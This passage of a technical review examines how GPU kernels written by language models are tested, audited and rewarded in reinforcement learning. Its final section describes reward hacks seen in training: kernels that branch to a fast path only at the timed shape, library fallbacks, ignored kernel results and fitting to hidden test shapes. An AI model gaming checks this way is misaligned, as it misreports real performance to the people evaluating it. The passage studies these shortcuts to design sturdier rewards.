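suite = []
while some mutants are still alive:
    add the input that kills the most of them
    remove the mutants it kills
```

In the row-sum example, this picks the spike first, because it kills three mutants, and then the other two useful inputs. Du and colleagues applied the procedure to each task. To test whether the chosen inputs also catch other faults, they then picked inputs using half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half:

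| Inputs per task | All mutants | Held-out mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws (KernelBench) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

A typical pair has one input of ordinary random numbers and one aimed at a particular weakness. The pair detects more faults than five random draws, so the gain comes from the choice of inputs rather than from running more tests.

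The scores near 100% partly reflect how mutants are counted. A mutant counts only if some input in the collection kills it, so the full collection scores 100% by definition. The held-out mutants meet the same condition and come from the same rules and kernels. The 94.8% therefore shows that the chosen inputs catch similar faults elsewhere in the code, but not how well they would catch new kinds of faults.

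#### How the targeted inputs were made

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the targeted inputs. Its instructions described the families of faults that the official check misses, ways to attack each family, and the largest magnitudes that correct kernels can handle. To measure the value of this information, Du and colleagues took 1,154 mutants that the official inputs miss and varied what the model knew:

| Information given | Mutants killed |
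|---|---|
| None (a random fuzzer without the model) | 21.6% |
| A warning that tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| Fault families and safe magnitudes | 61.0% |
| The code of ten mutants | 57.3% |

The model given the fault families wrote more test suites per task than the others, so its measured lead is an upper bound on its real advantage. Still, a general description of the faults worked about as well as seeing their code. Du and colleagues think the model fitted its inputs too closely to the ten examples.

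At least some of the targeted inputs change the shape. The released data, *KernelBench-M*, includes a sample record for a softmax kernel with a missing barrier. The official inputs don't expose this fault, but an input called `T2_misaligned_batch` does. Several rule descriptions also call for sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks.

### Planted faults and real ones

A high score is useful only if suites that catch planted faults also catch real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes earlier research on ordinary software, which found that carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well a suite detects real faults, but that faults planted by hand made suites look worse than they were.

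*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a later, large study that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection after controlling for suite size. Larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults, so size alone can produce a correlation. A mutation score of 98% therefore doesn't mean a 98% chance of catching a real bug. The weak correlation matters less when comparing suites on the same mutants, especially when the smaller suite scores higher.

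There is little direct evidence for kernels. Du and colleagues asked a language model for 60 optimized kernels without telling it about their fault families, and three were wrong. One did not compile, one crashed because it loaded several numbers at once from a misaligned address, and one returned wrong values from a matrix multiplication fused with a normalization. The last two bugs fit the families, but two are too few to show that the families are complete.

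The mutated kernels are also simpler than the fastest kernels. They don't use Tensor Cores or load the next tile while computing the current one, so no mutant has a fault in code that does either. Each mutant contains only one change, which excludes bugs that arise only when two mistakes interact. Because of these limits, Du and colleagues use the score to compare suites and to show that particular faults go undetected, not to certify that a passing kernel is correct.

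### KernelMutate's 450 unresolved faults

Li and colleagues mutated published kernels instead of kernels written for the purpose. They made 1,646 mutants from the fastest accepted kernels for 90 KernelBench tasks, one kernel per task, with at most three mutants per kernel for each kind of change. Their basic check, like Du and colleagues', used up to five random draws of fp32 inputs and a tolerance of 0.01.

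| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 571 |
| Caught by the basic check | 539 |
| Equivalent | 9 |
| Missed by the basic check but exposed later | 77 |
| Unresolved | 450 |

Most of the unusable mutants (441) came from 22 kernels that failed even before mutation. Eight of these kernels gave outputs that didn't match the reference, although they had passed an earlier check. The rest crashed or could not be set up for a fair comparison.

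After the basic check, Li and colleagues tried up to 32 more inputs on each surviving mutant, and then up to 103 on those still undetected. Special values, such as extreme magnitudes or sparse tensors, exposed 69 of the 77 mutants detected, while random draws exposed five. The other three were two fp16 failures and a crash.

An unresolved mutant may be equivalent to the original, or it may contain a fault that the tolerance hides or that no tested input exposes. Since the larger search varied the values but not the shapes, a damaged guard that matters only for a leftover tile would remain unresolved.

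These mutants limit what anyone can say about the detection rate:

| Assumption | Basic check misses |
|---|---|
| All 450 are harmless | 77 of 616 (12.5%) |
| All 450 are real faults | 527 of 1,066 (49.4%) |

Leaving out the 450 gives a single number only by assuming the answer. The same calculation for Du and colleagues' smaller tasks gives a range of 16.9% to 25.7%, which is narrower because they found witnesses for a larger share of their mutants.

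Even the 12.5% is not a strict miss rate. Two of the 77 failures appeared only in fp16, which the basic check didn't cover. The later searches also compared each mutant with the original kernel instead of the reference, and two kernels can each be within tolerance of the reference but not of each other. For example, if the reference returns 1, absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01 allow a difference of 0.02. An original that returns 1.019 and a mutant that returns 0.981 would both pass, but they differ from each other by 0.038.

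Li and colleagues also tested whether the types of input that expose faults in some tasks also expose faults in others, which is a harder test than holding out mutants within a task. They ranked input types by how well each had exposed faults in some tasks, then looked up the results for 75 faults in other tasks. For 51 of the 75, at least one of the top eight types was known to expose the fault. For the other 24, the records were too incomplete to tell.

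### Sarkar's ten bugs under eleven strategies

Small sets of hand-planted bugs take much less work to use than thousands of mutants, but they can give misleading results. The first nine of Sarkar's faulty kernels had passed a fixed-shape check, yet each of the eleven strategies that Li and colleagues tried, including one that used just five plain random draws, caught all ten.

The two checks used different tolerances. In the re-run, the strategy with five plain draws set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. Most of the other strategies used Sarkar's tolerances for each operation and dtype, but applied them as relative limits as well as absolute ones. The shapes apparently changed too. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the inputs behind some false alarms, one attention test had a single query and another with the same shape setting had eight, so the shape depended on the random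 seed.

The faulty Triton softmax fails only when a row leaves a spare position, so at least one of the plain draws must have had a row length that left one. Another faulty kernel, a leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the draws must also have included negative numbers. KernelBench's check uses one shape per task and often only positive numbers, so the re-run doesn't show that the check would catch all ten bugs.

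Sarkar's claim is also too broad. Simple calculations show what a fixed-shape check would do with inputs between 0 and 1, rows of 1,024 elements and both tolerances at 0.01:

| Bug | Correct and faulty results | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GELU without its factor of 0.5 | 0.84 and 1.68 for an input of 1 | Caught |
| SiLU, another activation function, with a doubled input to its sigmoid | 0.73 and 0.88 for an input of 1 | Caught |
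| RMSNorm without the square root | 1.73 and 3.00 for an input of 1 | Caught |
| Division by the norm without the square root | 0.054 and 0.003 for an input of 1 | Caught |
| Matrix multiplication that overwrites its total | About 256 and far less | Caught |
| Attention without scaling | Differences of several hundredths | Caught |
| Leaky ReLU with the wrong slope | Identical | Missed |
| Two softmax kernels with wrong spare positions | Identical | Missed |

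Such a check would miss three of the nine faults. With longer rows, it could also miss a fourth, the omitted square root in the division by the norm, because every correct output in KernelBench's own version of that task is below the absolute tolerance.

Sarkar says the benchmark missed the bugs that don't depend on shape because its tolerance was larger than the error. For GELU, the absolute tolerance would have to be above 0.8. The claim therefore holds for faults that the benchmark's particular shape, values or tolerance hide, but not for all nine.

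Every strategy caught all ten faults, so the collection can't show which one detects more. KernelBench's five draws caught 83.1% of Du and colleagues' mutants, and a suite with that detection rate would have about a 16% chance of catching all of ten randomly chosen faults. Reliably distinguishing a suite that catches 83% of faults from one that catches 92% would take roughly 200 faults.

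## What broader tests find in kernels already accepted

A mutation score shows which faults a suite can catch, but not how many generated kernels are faulty. To measure that, a tester has to run a broader suite on kernels that language models wrote and an earlier check accepted. Shah and Shrestha did this with 2,638 Triton kernels, and Li and colleagues with 838 CUDA kernels. The failure rates they found range from less than 5% to more than 90%, depending on which kernels and failures one counts.

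### 2,638 Triton kernels with a recorded speedup

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained a model to write Triton kernels, starting from examples by GPT-5. GPT-5 had five rounds per task. After each round, a program ran the code, compared its output with a PyTorch reference on random inputs, and returned the errors or timings for the next attempt. The published collection contains 8,920 of these examples, each ending in a kernel. Shah and Shrestha narrowed it down in four steps:

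| Kernels kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, running totals, normalization, convolution and reductions | 3,134 |
| Those with a recorded speedup | 2,970 |
| Those with a floating-point input that the tests can change | 2,919 |
| Those without a compiler or sandbox failure during the audit | 2,638 |

The last step favours the kernels, because it drops 281 failures instead of counting them.

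A kernel counts as accepted here if the collection records a speedup for it. The collection has no column for correctness, but Liu and colleagues measured speed only for kernels that had passed their correctness check, so a recorded speedup is reasonable evidence that a kernel passed. A kernel that passed then may still fail an ordinary test today. When Shah and Shrestha ran a copy of KernelBench's check with five draws and a tolerance of 0.01, 166 of the 2,638 kernels failed. With the current fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, about 15% failed.

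### Results by check

Ten of the verifier's twelve checks applied to these kernels. The other two need gradients or information from the compiler. In all, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check or did not run.

| Failure | Kernels | Share of kernels the check applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Turns NaN or infinity into an ordinary number | 868 | 34.2% |
| Wrong values on varied inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
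| Fails at a new shape | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps no fp32 running total for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Too much error when the order of summation changes | 351 | 13.7% |
| Wrong in fp16 or bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats subnormals differently from the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Wrong on inputs designed to expose a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
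| Returns its output on the wrong device | 45 | 1.8% |

The varied inputs include zeros, numbers around 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶, subnormals and long sequences. The percentages don't add up to 62.1% because many kernels failed several checks.

No single check accounts for the overall failure rate. Removing the check for NaN and infinity lowers it to 42.9%, and removing any other check changes it by less than five points. Shah and Shrestha also report that 54.7% of kernels still fail after they remove every check whose result could be disputed over tolerance. This overstates what they removed, because the checks on varied inputs and new shapes remain, and both compare ordinary numbers within a tolerance.

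### Taking the 39.5% apart

Shah and Shrestha's strongest claim is that 1,043 kernels (39.5%) fail in ways that no tolerance could excuse. They count five kinds of failure, and some kernels have more than one:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Turns NaN or infinity into an ordinary number | 868 |
| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 126 |
| Does not run | 62 |
| Returns memory that a later call overwrites | 25 |
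| Causes a CUDA error during the checks | 16 |

Without the check for NaN and infinity, only 229 kernels remain, or 8.7%. The other choices change the share much less. Leaving out the 62 kernels that did not run makes it 38.1%, and adding the check on subnormals makes it 43.7%.

Whether 39.5% or 8.7% is the better figure depends on whether a kernel must return NaN wherever the PyTorch module it replaces does. Shah and Shrestha argue that it must, because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular module. Passing NaNs on also has a practical use. While they were training a model with their own kernels, a parameter drifted until the model's internal state blew up and produced a NaN near step 250. They noticed the problem because their kernels passed the NaN on instead of replacing it with an ordinary number, which would have hidden the fault.

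However, a kernel can lose a NaN even when its author took no shortcuts. Triton's `tl.maximum` ignores a NaN by default, as CUDA's `fmaxf` does. This may partly explain why reductions, which include finding a maximum, have the highest rate of tolerance-free failures, at 59.1%. Other types of operation have rates between 25% and 35%.

The 39.5% matters little to a developer who can guarantee finite inputs. But the 8.7% is not the full share of kernels that fail on finite inputs, because it excludes wrong values that can be detected only by checking outputs against a tolerance.

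### How well the four defences hold up

An obvious objection is that the verifier is simply too strict. Shah and Shrestha offer four answers.

As a control, Shah and Shrestha ran the verifier on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed every check that applied. Six of them had helped to set the tolerances, so only one tests those tolerances independently. The control is weakest for shapes, because the shape check applied to only one kernel. Another kernel had originally failed that check because it didn't confirm that two of its tensors had the same number of channels. Shah and Shrestha added the missing test to the kernel and its reference, but the reference then rejected the mismatched input, so the check no longer applied. The verifier had found a real gap, but this control can't show how often the shape check flags correct kernels.

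They also added errors of known size to correct results to find how large an error must be for each check to fail. For the checks with varied values and new shapes, this limit is 147 times the rounding error of a correct kernel and 1/57 the size of the smallest real fault they considered. Those margins are comfortable for fp32 arithmetic, but a kernel that multiplies matrices in TF32 has much larger rounding errors and could fail without having a real fault. However, excluding all matrix multiplications only lowers the overall failure rate from 62.1% to 61.9%, so TF32 can't explain the result.

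Their copy of KernelBench's check agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This confirms that they copied the check faithfully, but it is not evidence about their own verifier.

Finally, they examined by hand 31 kernels that the standard check had accepted and the verifier had rejected:

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Broken outright | 16 |
| A real error, but one that depends on the tolerance | 8 |
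| Out of scope | 7 |

Of the 16 broken kernels, 11 failed a check that needs no tolerance, two returned NaN for finite inputs, and three exceeded a threshold. Shah and Shrestha picked the cases to cover every type of failure, so 16 out of 31 doesn't estimate the share of disputed kernels that are broken. They also based their verdicts on what each check means, so the exercise can't persuade anyone who rejects the rule about NaN. The seven discarded cases show that the verifier's rejections need some review. One was an operation with no floating-point input to change, although the collection listed its kernel with a 36× speedup. The audit's filters later removed it.

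Shah and Shrestha also argue from the direction of the disagreements. The standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected 14 that the verifier accepted. They say that a check that was merely stricter would disagree in both directions. But a stricter version of the same check would reject everything the original rejects and more, so its disagreements would all go one way. The counts therefore don't rebut the objection.

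Tightening the standard check's tolerance is a better test of whether the verifier differs from it mainly in strictness. At a tolerance of 0.01, the check accepts 2,472 kernels, and 60% of them fail the verifier. At 0.0001 for fp32, it accepts about 2,230, and 57% of those fail. If strictness were the main difference, a tolerance a hundred times tighter should have reduced the failure rate much more.

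The result also doesn't depend on one software version. With an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of a sample of 245 kernels failed.

### Failures at changed shapes

The shape check changes the batch size, length and width of the inputs. It applies to a kernel only if the reference runs at the new shape. For instance, a layer with weights for 1,000 columns can't process an input with 1,001, so its replacement can't fail the check at that width. Of the roughly 2,320 kernels the check applied to, 420 failed, or 18.1%. Those failures are 15.9% of all 2,638 kernels.

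The 420 include kernels that rejected the new shape and others that returned wrong numbers, but Shah and Shrestha don't report how many did each. Counting outright rejections as tolerance-free failures would add only 40 kernels to the 1,043. Other kernels that rejected a shape may already be among the 1,043 for a different reason, so 40 is the minimum number of kernels that did so.

The 420 also include kernels that fail for reasons other than shape specialization. A kernel that is wrong at its original shape will usually be wrong at others too, and some of these kernels fail even the standard check. A cleaner measure would count only kernels that are correct at the original shape and fail at a new one. Anyone could calculate it, because Shah and Shrestha have published the verdict and reason for every failed check on each kernel.

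#### The CUDA kernels from Sakana AI

The most direct evidence on shape-specialized kernels comes from a smaller sample. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, published about 30,000 CUDA kernels written by its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translates PyTorch operations to CUDA and then speeds them up. Shah and Shrestha took the first 214 kernels for single operations that the archive marked as correct and that fitted their test format. One timed out. Of the remaining 213, 43 failed for reasons other than precision:

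| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Fails at a new shape | 37 |
| Treats subnormals differently from the reference | 9 |
| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 4 |
| Wrong values on varied inputs | 1 |

Six kernels appear in more than one row. Only one kernel in the sample failed on varied values, so at least 36 of the 37 passed the ordinary value tests but failed when the shape changed, as one would expect from code written for particular sizes.

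The published results don't show whether the 37 kernels crashed, refused to run or returned wrong numbers. Shah and Shrestha call the problem "shape rigidity" and write that this sample has no silent errors, but they base this on the results on varied values. The difference matters because a refusal is safe under a contract with a guarded range, while users may unknowingly rely on a silent wrong answer.

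*Kernel Contracts* presents Sakana AI's kernels as a case of silent failure at untested shapes. But the exploits it lists (removing redundant operations, hard-coding outputs for certain inputs and relying on particular weights) don't have to involve shape, so they don't show what happened in the 37 failures.

A kernel can also stay correct at a new shape but lose its speed advantage. Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), timed optimized kernels at shapes not used during optimization. The kernels for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept their advantage, but the gains on other tasks carried over less well. Speed across a range of shapes therefore has to be measured separately from correctness.

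### Varied values in 838 CUDA kernels

Li and colleagues drew their 838 kernels from three published collections: 85 from CUDA-L1, 227 from Sakana AI's archive and 526 from KernelBench's own samples. All had passed a check at their source. The team first repeated a basic check with five random draws and an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. It accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and was inconclusive for 113.

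The basic check rejected a fifth of the published kernels, partly because of the tolerance used. In a subset of 668 kernels, it rejected 160 at a tolerance of 0.0001 and 109 at 0.01. Software problems also contributed, as 58 of the 838 kernels failed while Python was importing them or setting up the model.

Wider tests then found fp32 failures in 136 of the 548 accepted kernels, or 24.8%. (Another 362 failed only in fp16 or bf16, mostly by refusing the input. Including them raises the rate to 91%.) The type of test mattered far more than the number of tests:

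| Tests per kernel | Failures among all 838 | Failures among the 548 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws | 177 | 0 |
| 32 random draws | 179 | 3 |
| 32 draws from eight distributions | 289 | 113 |
| 32 tests with boundary values | 309 | 132 |

Testing with 32 draws instead of five caught three more kernels but missed one that the five draws had caught, a net gain of two. With the same number of tests, varied distributions added 112 and boundary values added 132.

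Most of the 136 fp32 failures don't depend on extreme inputs. Varied distributions exposed 113 of them and boundary values 132, so at least 109 kernels failed both kinds of test. That overlap is reassuring because the boundary tests, unlike the varied distributions, also flagged some of Sarkar's correct kernels. For the same reason, the safer figure is the 113 failures, or 20.6% of the accepted kernels.

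Even that figure may include some harmless rounding. In one fused kernel, 403 of 277 million outputs were outside the tolerance, and the largest error was 0.00023. In two other kernels, Li and colleagues report a single output out of 1.9 billion that was off by 0.00014. They did not determine whether these errors are faults. In 41 of the 136 kernels, NaNs or infinities appeared in different places than in the reference output. Rounding near an ordinary number can't explain that, but the reference itself may be wrong on extreme inputs.

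These results do not measure shape coverage, because every scored test used the shape recorded for the task. The tests with other batch sizes were not scored.

#### The same kernels inside small networks

In their follow-up, Li and colleagues placed many of the kernels in networks and compared the others directly with their references. They used up to 32 ordinary and 16 structured inputs per kernel, with an fp32 tolerance of 0.01. In fp32, 665 of the 838 kernels ran their custom code and gave a usable comparison. Of these, 30 (4.5%) crashed or produced a mismatch in at least one test. The looser tolerance probably explains much of the difference from the earlier 24.8%, and the follow-up tests also used fewer unusual values.

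One of the 30 was a layer-normalization kernel that matched its reference on 36 inputs but differed by 0.128 when every input value was 0.1. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for a constant input, so the likely cause is a small rounding error that the division magnified.

Another kernel had passed all 24 scored tests in the main study because its published entry point called only PyTorch and never used the custom CUDA function in the file. When Li and colleagues called that function directly, it returned a tensor with three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer raised an error. Testers should therefore confirm that the custom code runs before they interpret a pass.

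#### A conflict over Sakana AI's kernels

Both studies tested kernels from Sakana AI's archive. Li and colleagues found fp32 failures in 24 of the 71 kernels that their basic check accepted. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels on varied values and found only one failure.

The two studies sampled the archive differently, which may explain this. Li and colleagues chose one kernel per task, while Shah and Shrestha took the first ones that fitted their format. The archive averages about 120 kernels per task, so if it groups them by task, the first 214 could be versions of a few operations. The tests also differed, so sampling may not be the whole explanation, but it is a good reason not to treat 37 out of 213 as a rate for the entire archive.

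### Which rate answers which question

A third study, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), checked CUDA kernels from CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's archive for wrong outputs and for library calls that perform the main computation. Of the 291 kernels that had passed KernelBench's check and that the audit could assess, 69.8% failed. Such library calls appeared in 67.4% of the kernels, and 4.1% had wrong outputs. The high failure rate therefore comes mostly from the study's own ban on these calls, which not all of the original tasks imposed.

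The low rate of wrong outputs fits the results for repeated random draws. Li and colleagues looked more closely at 62 of the kernels with wrong outputs. For each one, 14 of the 16 tests had used new draws from the task's own input generator. The audit also missed a shape-specialized kernel they had planted, and it doesn't count optimization for a fixed shape as a violation.

| Kernels | Required behaviour | What the tests varied | What counts as failure | Share failing |
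|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,638 Triton kernels (Shah and Shrestha) | Behave like the PyTorch module | Values, shapes, dtypes, non-finite values and repeated runs | Any failed check, or not running | 62.1% |
| The same | The same | The same | Only failures that need no tolerance | 39.5% |
| The same | The same, except for NaN and infinity | The same, without non-finite values | Only failures that need no tolerance | 8.7% |
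| About 2,320 of the same | Work at other shapes the module accepts | Shapes | A refusal or wrong values | 18.1% |
| 213 CUDA kernels (Shah and Shrestha) | Work at other shapes the module accepts | Shapes | A failed shape check, type not reported | 17.4% |
| 548 CUDA kernels (KernelMutate, Li and colleagues) | Match the module on finite fp32 inputs at the recorded shape | Values | A mismatch in the output, or a changed input | 24.8% |
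| 665 CUDA kernels (KernelMutate follow-up) | Match in fp32, inside a network where possible | Random draws and some structured inputs | A crash, or a mismatch at a tolerance of 0.01 | 4.5% |
| 291 CUDA kernels (KernelAudit, Li and colleagues) | Match the reference on valid inputs | Mostly new random draws in the cases examined | Wrong outputs only | 4.1% |

KernelMutate provides the best estimate, 21% to 25%, of how often an accepted kernel gives wrong fp32 results at the shape it was written for. The 21% figure includes only failures on the eight ordinary distributions. The audit of Triton kernels found that a similar share, 23.6%, gave wrong values on varied inputs, although some of those kernels would also have failed the standard check.

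For a developer who plans to use kernels at other sizes, the relevant figure is the 17% to 18% that failed when the shape changed. Neither sample separates refusals from wrong answers, so this is a rate of unsupported shapes rather than silent errors. The 62.1% matters only to someone who needs a complete replacement for the PyTorch module, including its NaN handling and support for other dtypes.

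These rates are shares of kernels, so they are not comparable with the 16.9% of planted faults that KernelBench's check missed.

The rates in the table may also be out of date. GPT-5 wrote the Triton kernels and the CUDA collections date from 2025, so none of the rates was measured on kernels written by current models.

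## Using the suite inside a speedup reward

A training program may score a thousand kernels before each update to the model, so a suite used in a reward has to be fast as well as broad. The program also has to measure speed at more than one shape. Otherwise, a kernel that is correct everywhere but fast only at the timed shape can earn the full reward.

### One training step

An efficient program runs the cheap checks first and stops at the first failure:

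```
search the code for banned calls     # a fraction of a second
compile the kernel
run two or three revealing inputs    # such as an odd size with negative values
run the rest of the suite
time the kernel at several shapes    # only if every output was correct
```

The revealing inputs can come from a small optimized suite, since two well-chosen inputs catch most planted faults. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same order of stages in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* to train a model that writes Triton kernels for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

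Compilation can take longer than many of the tests. For CUDA kernels it takes at least a minute, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The system it describes writes eight kernels per round and uses language models to check the code for compilation, memory and numerical errors. It then compiles and runs only the four most promising kernels. On small test sets, the language models' checks were right 73% to 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which kernels to test, but a reward based on these checks would often punish correct kernels.

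### What each layer costs and catches

In KernelMutate, Li and colleagues also recorded the cost of each kind of test:

| Tests per kernel | GPU hours per 1,000 kernels | Kernels flagged, of 838 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws | 24.7 | 177 |
| 32 random draws | 87.0 | 179 |
| 32 draws from eight distributions | 112.0 | 289 |
| 32 tests with boundary values | 114.4 | 309 |
| fp16 and bf16 tests, plus unscored checks | 23.7 | 682 |
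| Full suite | 77.7 | 692 |
| Suite chosen from patterns in the source code | 57.5 | 692 |

Increasing the number of random draws from five to 32 took about 26 GPU hours for each additional kernel flagged. Switching to varied distributions took about 39 minutes per additional kernel, and switching to boundary values took about 34 minutes.

Nearly all failures in the fp16 and bf16 tests come from kernels that don't run at all, so these tests are less useful than their failure count per unit of compute suggests. Because testing stops at a kernel's first failure, these failures also explain why the full suite took less compute than 32 random draws. If the contract covers only fp32, only the first four rows are relevant.

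Testing time adds up quickly in training. If each step scores 1,000 kernels on 100 GPUs, five random draws take about 15 minutes and the boundary tests take about 69 minutes. Ordering the tests well reduces the time spent on faulty kernels. In the boundary suite, half of the kernels that failed did so within 56 seconds, and the first test took 54 seconds on average. A correct kernel has to run every test, however, so ordering saves less time as the model improves.

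Every scored test used the kernel's recorded shape, so the table doesn't show how much time new shapes would add. A compiled CUDA kernel can usually run at another shape without recompiling. Triton compiles a new version whenever a size the code treats as a constant changes, so a suite with many shapes can take longer with Triton.

### Fast at one shape, ordinary everywhere else

Correctness tests can't detect a kernel that is fast only at the timed shape. For the row sum, it could look like this:

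```python
def row_sum(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 1000):
        return fast_row_sum(x)      # 4 times as fast as PyTorch
    return torch.sum(x, dim=1)      # PyTorch itself
```

This code gives the right answer at every shape, so it passes every shape test. If the program times only the 4,096 by 1,000 matrix, it records a speedup of 4, the same as it would for a kernel that is four times as fast at every shape.

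The code may still be useful, because a fast path with a fallback is a legitimate way to specialize. If 90% of the time an application spends on row sums goes to this one shape, the overall speedup for row sums is 1 / (0.9/4 + 0.1), or about 3.1. But it would be wrong to credit the code with a speedup of 4 at shapes where it is no faster.

Some training programs ban library fallbacks. The static analysis by Zhou and colleagues lets the code around a kernel allocate memory and reshape tensors, but not call PyTorch's compute operations. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model for Moore Threads GPUs, gives no speed reward to code with forbidden fallbacks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including calling the original operator and running a kernel but ignoring its result. It uses static analysis and a language-model judge to catch them.

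A run-time check for fallbacks has to cover every shape. Liu and colleagues record which Triton kernels run and reject code that launches none, having seen a model write code that skipped its own kernel depending on PyTorch's training mode. If `fast_row_sum` were a Triton kernel, the row-sum code would pass this check at 4,096 by 1,000, because the custom kernel runs at that shape.

Even a perfectly enforced ban doesn't solve the problem, since the model can write its own slow general kernel for the other shapes. The ban also rules out useful fallbacks, such as calling PyTorch for a transposed matrix. Timing several shapes avoids both problems.

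### Averaging speed over several shapes

Suppose the program times eight shapes, and the row-sum code has a speedup of 4 at one of them and 1 at the other seven. The geometric mean is then:

(4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/8) = 1.19

The choice of average matters more when one speedup is extreme, like the 374× for the ReLU code that returned its input:

| Speedups at eight shapes | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
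|---|---|---|
| 4 at one shape, 1 at seven | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| 374 at one shape, 1 at seven | 47.6 | 2.10 |
| 2 at all eight | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from AMD, uses the arithmetic mean without an upper limit, so one extreme result can dominate a kernel's score. Even the geometric mean ranks the kernel with one extreme speedup slightly ahead of the one that is twice as fast on every shape. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) limits the rewarded speedup to 16×. Applying that limit to each shape would reduce the first kernel's geometric mean from 2.10 to 1.41, below the other kernel's 2.

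Equal weights make sense only if the shapes matter equally. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that takes 440 shapes for 30 operators from records of production use and weights the results by importance. A speedup reward could weight its results the same way.

Benchmarking more shapes adds little time. With 10 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, as in AgentKernelArena, timing a 3-millisecond kernel and its reference at eight shapes takes about 5 seconds.

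Very small shapes are unsuitable for timing. KernelAudit timed each reference against itself and discarded the measurement if the results varied too much. Only 17% of references that finished in under 0.5 milliseconds passed, compared with 57% of those that took at least 2 milliseconds. The tests ran on a shared machine without a fixed GPU clock speed, so a dedicated machine may do better. A suite can test correctness on 257 elements and measure speed on a large matrix with irregular dimensions, such as 4,097 by 393,217.

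The program also needs a rule for failed measurements. Zhou and colleagues retry a failed measurement up to three times, then average only the shapes with valid measurements. If a kernel is slow at a shape and also prevents the program from timing it there, omitting that shape raises the kernel's average. Withholding the speed reward until every required shape has a valid time would prevent this.

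### When a kernel fails at one shape

If a kernel is wrong at one of eight shapes, the program can withhold the whole speed reward or only that shape's share. Withholding only the share can give a faulty kernel a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose removing a guard raises a kernel's speedup from 3 to 4 but makes its output wrong at one shape. The faulty kernel still beats the correct kernel's score of 3, with 3.5 if the program counts the wrong shape as 0 in an arithmetic mean, or 3.36 if it counts that shape as 1 in a geometric mean.

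For this reason, a wrong answer at any required shape should cancel the speed reward. Zhou et al. and Younesian et al. both follow this rule, and *FastKernels* counts an operator as correct only if it is right in every case. If the contract lets a kernel refuse some shapes, a kernel that returns an error for one of them can lose only that shape's share of the reward, because no caller receives a wrong answer.

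Giving no credit at all to kernels with a wrong answer can make learning harder. Zhou and colleagues build on GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, the model learns nothing from that task, and a broader suite makes this more likely early in training. Their reward therefore includes partial credit:

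reward = 0.02·(no banned code) + 0.15·(compiles) + 0.60·(share of cases passed) + 0.13·(all cases passed) + 0.40·min(speedup/2, 1)

The conditions in brackets count as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the speed term applies only if every case passes. A kernel that passes seven of eight cases earns 0.695, however fast it is. A correct kernel always earns more than 0.90, and one that only matches PyTorch's speed earns 1.10. A nearly correct kernel therefore earns more than one that doesn't compile, but never more than a correct one.

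Partial credit makes testing slower because the program has to run every case to calculate the share that passed. A compromise is to run the revealing inputs first, stop if any of them fails, and calculate partial credit only for kernels that pass them all.

### Visible, hidden and fresh shapes

A model that knows the test shapes can write a separate branch for each one. The prompt from Zhou and colleagues has a section for the test cases, and AgentKernelArena also shows its agents several shapes. Younesian and colleagues do this to encourage kernels that work at many sizes. The agents also need some typical shapes to tune for.

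Hiding the shapes prevents direct copying, but repeated scoring against a fixed hidden set leaks information about them. Suppose the longest hidden row has between 1 and 4,096 elements. A kernel that handles only rows of up to 2,048 elements passes if the longest hidden row is within that limit, so a single pass or fail halves the range. Twelve scores are enough to find the exact length. This matters even if the model doesn't search deliberately, because training reinforces any shortcut that works on the hidden set. Partial credit leaks more than a pass or fail, and a detailed error message may include the shape itself.

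File protection stops a model from altering the tests but not from fitting its kernels to them. Zhou and colleagues, for example, check that the reference and test inputs haven't changed, and AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* say that the scoring code is outside the files an agent can edit.

Drawing new shapes at each training step keeps the model from tailoring kernels to a fixed set, but a kernel that is wrong at 10% of shapes still passes eight random ones 43% of the time. If the reward is the speedup for kernels that pass and zero for those that fail, a faulty kernel with a speedup of 5 earns 2.15 on average, more than a correct kernel with a speedup of 2. Each draw should therefore include boundary shapes as well as random ones. Under GRPO, all attempts at a task should also get the same draw, or some will score higher only because their shapes were easier.

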